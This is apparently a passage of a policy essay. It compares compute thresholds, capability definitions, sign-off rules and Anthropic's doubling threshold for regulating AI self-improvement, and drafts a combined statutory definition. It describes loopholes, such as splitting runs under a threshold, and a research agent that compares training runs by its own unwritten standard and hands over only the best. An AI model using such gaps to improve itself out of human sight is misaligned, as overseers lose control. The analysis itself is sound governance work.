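The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a compute threshold. Senator Sanders introduced the Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*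 (2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a lower, worldwide limit. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would forbid training either model again. The House bill's threshold would cover neither. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, uses 10²⁶, according to a summary on Congress Docket. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

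A threshold like this correctly exempts the rainfall sweep, but it prohibits the same sweep when the model is large. During the bill's pause, an engineer would not be allowed to try three learning rates for fine-tuning a covered model, even if each attempt used a millionth of the original computing power.

It also places few limits on small searches with a lot of freedom. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so they would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and didn't train a model.

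A compute threshold mostly avoids the problem of levels, because nobody has to decide whose objective counts. But legislators still have to specify which operations to add together. Suppose a company trains nine versions of a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each and keeps the best. That version took less than 10²⁵ operations, but the whole search took 1.8 × 10²⁵. The draft treaty addresses this by counting "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs, although "large-scale" would need a number. This gap is much easier to close than the one in the fixed-objective test, since a legislature can require developers to add up all the operations.

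### Restrictions on research

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take 10²³ in a little over four years. The secretary in the House bill would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep covering the same capabilities, and a single invention could make even that reduction too small. By the same estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

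MIRI's researchers would therefore restrict some research too, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Under the draft treaty, a new international agency would control or ban improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, including architectures, optimisers and reinforcement learning algorithms. The restrictions could cover an architecture search or a successor to DiscoRL, Google DeepMind's system for learning reinforcement learning rules, however little computing power either used.

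But the treaty's definition of these methods excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. It therefore seems not to cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose language model stays frozen. Scher and colleagues say their plan focuses on training because controls on running existing models would be more invasive. They want the agreement in force before AI can automate AI research. This exclusion matters much more if a company already has a model that can do so.

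For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist. This is close to a rule that limits a search to changes listed in advance, so the proposal restricts how an objective can be pursued without mentioning the objective.

### Capability definitions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also permanently prohibit superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

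Under a rule of this kind, the legality of a search depends on what it produces. Neither the rainfall engineer nor anyone else whose search produced an ordinary system would have to prove anything. But a developer may find out only after the search whether it was legal, because, according to Scher and colleagues, the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The draft treaty deals with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the test is mostly how much computing power a developer uses.

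An earlier summary of the bill from Sanders and Casar had a wider definition. It included systems that only matched people across a broad range of domains, as well as any that someone could "easily" modify to do so. A model's legal status would therefore have depended on what a search could turn it into. A modification that takes a night of trying different prompts is probably easy, but a month of evolution on 10,000 chips is a much less clear case. The press release omits the phrase, which removes this difficulty but leaves a model outside the definition until a search has actually improved it.

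The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", one of which is a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If "functions" means the model's parameters, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't have this characteristic, but if it means anything that affects behaviour, even an office assistant that can edit its own settings file has it.

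The problem of levels recurs most clearly in descriptions of the bill's purpose. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". People chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark, and its agents then modified one another for 80 iterations. If a benchmark counts as human input, this wasn't recursive self-improvement, and a company could avoid the label by choosing a benchmark. If only approval of each change counts, the rainfall sweep also runs without human input. The definition therefore needs to specify which human input must be absent and at what point, just as the fixed-objective test needed to specify a level.

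In the press release, Casar uses a different phrase, describing AI developing new AI "instead of humans". That has much the same problem, because in 2016 Zoph and Le's controller, rather than a person, was choosing filter sizes. Neither phrase is a statutory definition, and a court would look first at the text of the bill.

### A doubling of progress

Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold at a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, and doesn't classify individual searches. At Google, AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time would count towards the total, and so would a routine sweep if its tuning software counted as AI. This threshold is in principle the most direct of the alternatives, because a runaway loop is worrying largely for its speed.

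The latest finding is METR's November estimate of a doubled rate on well-defined tasks, with roughly 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Whether that reaches the threshold depends on the baseline. Call the earlier rate 1 and the present rate 2:

- Measured against the earlier rate, AI supplied 80% of the increase and so raised the rate from 1 to 1.8.
- Measured against what the company would manage today without AI, the baseline is 1.2, because other causes supplied the remaining 20%. AI then multiplied the rate by 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

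Both figures fall short of a doubling, but METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. If the true rate is 3, the same calculations give 2.6 and about 2.1, which are both more than a doubling. Given that uncertainty, it isn't surprising that Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold yet.

The result also depends on which year is used as the baseline. Suppose AI progress each year is 1.8 times as fast as the year before. A company that always compares with the previous year will never find a doubling, even though progress after three years is almost six times as fast as at the start.

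The word "sustained" creates a delay. If it means six months, a company reaches the threshold only after making what used to be a year's progress. An outsider also can't calculate any of this without the developer's records, so a measured effect is harder to observe than the objective it was supposed to replace. Measured effects make more sense as a trigger for extra scrutiny of a company than as a way to distinguish one search from another.

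### Six systems under six tests

The table applies the tests to six systems. "Exempt" means that a search could go ahead as an ordinary tool, and "covered" means that the ban, or a duty to get approval, would apply. These are the tests in the columns:

- **Some level:** humans fixed at least one objective.
- **Named level:** humans wrote the rule that decides whether a changed system replaces the old one, and the search can't alter it.
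- **Named level, limited freedom:** the search also varies only settings that the developer listed before the run.
- **Human-written metric:** a person wrote the metric.
- **Sign-off:** a person must approve any changed system before it helps to build the next one.
- **Compute:** the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies.

The AlphaEvolve row refers to that system's search for the tile sizes used in training Gemini. The research agent is a language model that writes training code for its developer's next frontier model, starting from a person's instruction.

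| System | Some level | Named level | Named level, limited freedom | Human-written metric | Sign-off | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall sweep | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Architecture search | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| DiscoRL | Exempt | Exempt | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Exempt |
| AlphaEvolve | Exempt | Exempt | Disputed | Exempt | Disputed | Disputed |
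| Darwin Gödel Machine | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Disputed |
| Research agent | Exempt | Disputed | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered |

Zoph and Le's architecture search used 800 GPUs but was still far below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If each GPU managed 10 trillion operations a second, a generous assumption, all 800 would have needed about 40 years to reach the threshold, and the search lasted only weeks. DiscoRL was probably below it too, because its agents learned to play video games, and 10²⁵ operations would be an extraordinary budget for that.

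**DiscoRL** varies the parameters of its meta-network. Their number is fixed before the run, so a developer could call them listed settings, but nobody reading the list could tell what a given combination would do. The metric is disputed because programmers wrote the game scores, while software generated the targets that the agents trained towards. Someone could treat each update of the meta-network as a new generation that needs sign-off, since the meta-network trains agents whose experience then improves it. Requiring sign-off for each update seems excessive while the agents only play games. If a company used the learned rule to train a research agent, a person would have to approve that agent.

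**AlphaEvolve.** The tile search rewrites code, so it has limited freedom only if the law is concerned solely with code that proposes or accepts changes. The tile rule isn't an AI system and needs no approval of its own, but the next Gemini model would need approval. Assuming Gemini is a covered system, the compute cell depends on what counts as modifying it. The search only timed software on a chip and trained nothing, but Google then used the result to train Gemini.

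**The Darwin Gödel Machine.** People wrote the benchmark, but each agent proposes a feature and then works towards its own proposal, so a machine wrote some of the metrics. Under the compute threshold, the answer depends on what "system" means. If it means the language model alone, none of the 80 iterations modified a covered system. If it includes the surrounding code, all 80 did, provided the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

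**The research agent.** A person may decide which finished model to adopt, which would satisfy the named-level test. But the agent may have compared dozens of training runs by its own standard and handed over only the best one, in which case most replacements followed a rule nobody wrote. It is also unclear whether a person wrote the metric, because the metric changes with every task and the agent may write the tests.

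The first column is useless, as expected, and the second isn't much better. The columns for limited freedom and sign-off match in every row, and they are the only ones that cover both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the research agent but not the sweep or the architecture search. The limited freedom test depends on what a search is allowed to change, which is set before it starts, and the sign-off test depends on what happens to its result, so a combined definition could use both.

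### A combined definition

Here is one way to write it, with invented numbers in brackets:

> 1. A search is an ordinary tool if it meets conditions 2 and 3 and varies only settings that the developer listed before the run, each with its permitted values. The list may include up to [20] coefficients in a training objective. It may not include code, free text, or anything that proposes or accepts changes. Software that proposes candidates may learn from their scores.
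> 2. A person wrote the rule that decides whether a changed system replaces the earlier one. From the start of the run until the result goes into use, the search does not change that rule, and the parts it changes cannot write to it.
> 3. Neither the system under improvement nor any related model, earlier or later, wrote that rule or applies it.
> 4. Nobody may use the result of any other search to develop an AI system until a named person outside the team that ran the search has approved that use. Silence counts as refusal.
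> 5. The developer must report any search that uses more than [10²³] operations, including those used by discarded runs and by the models that proposed candidates.

The rainfall sweep and the architecture search are ordinary tools under this wording. The architecture search qualifies only because of the last sentence of condition 1, since its controller learns from each design's score. The other four systems could still run, but nobody could use their results to develop AI without approval. A stricter legislature could turn condition 4 into a prohibition.

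The definition needs some limit on the number of coefficients. If it allowed none, it would exclude a sweep over λ, the penalty weight in the three-level worked example. If it allowed any number, it would include DiscoRL, because a neural network is also a formula, with very many coefficients. The limit of twenty is arbitrary, but it would allow all thirteen settings in AlphaEvolve's matrix program, if a person had listed them, and exclude any neural network of useful size.

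Condition 4 reverses the default in the draft treaty, where 30 days without a response from the agency counts as approval, although the agency may extend the period. Under condition 5, computing power determines who has to report, not what is legal. This avoids punishing routine sweeps on large models, but a small open-ended search could break the other rules without anyone noticing.

The weakest words are "help to develop" in condition 4. An engineer who asks an updated chatbot to fix a typo in her training code has let it help, and if that counts, every update needs approval. A drafter could exempt minor help, but would then have to define "minor", the same difficulty ControlAI had with "a major role".
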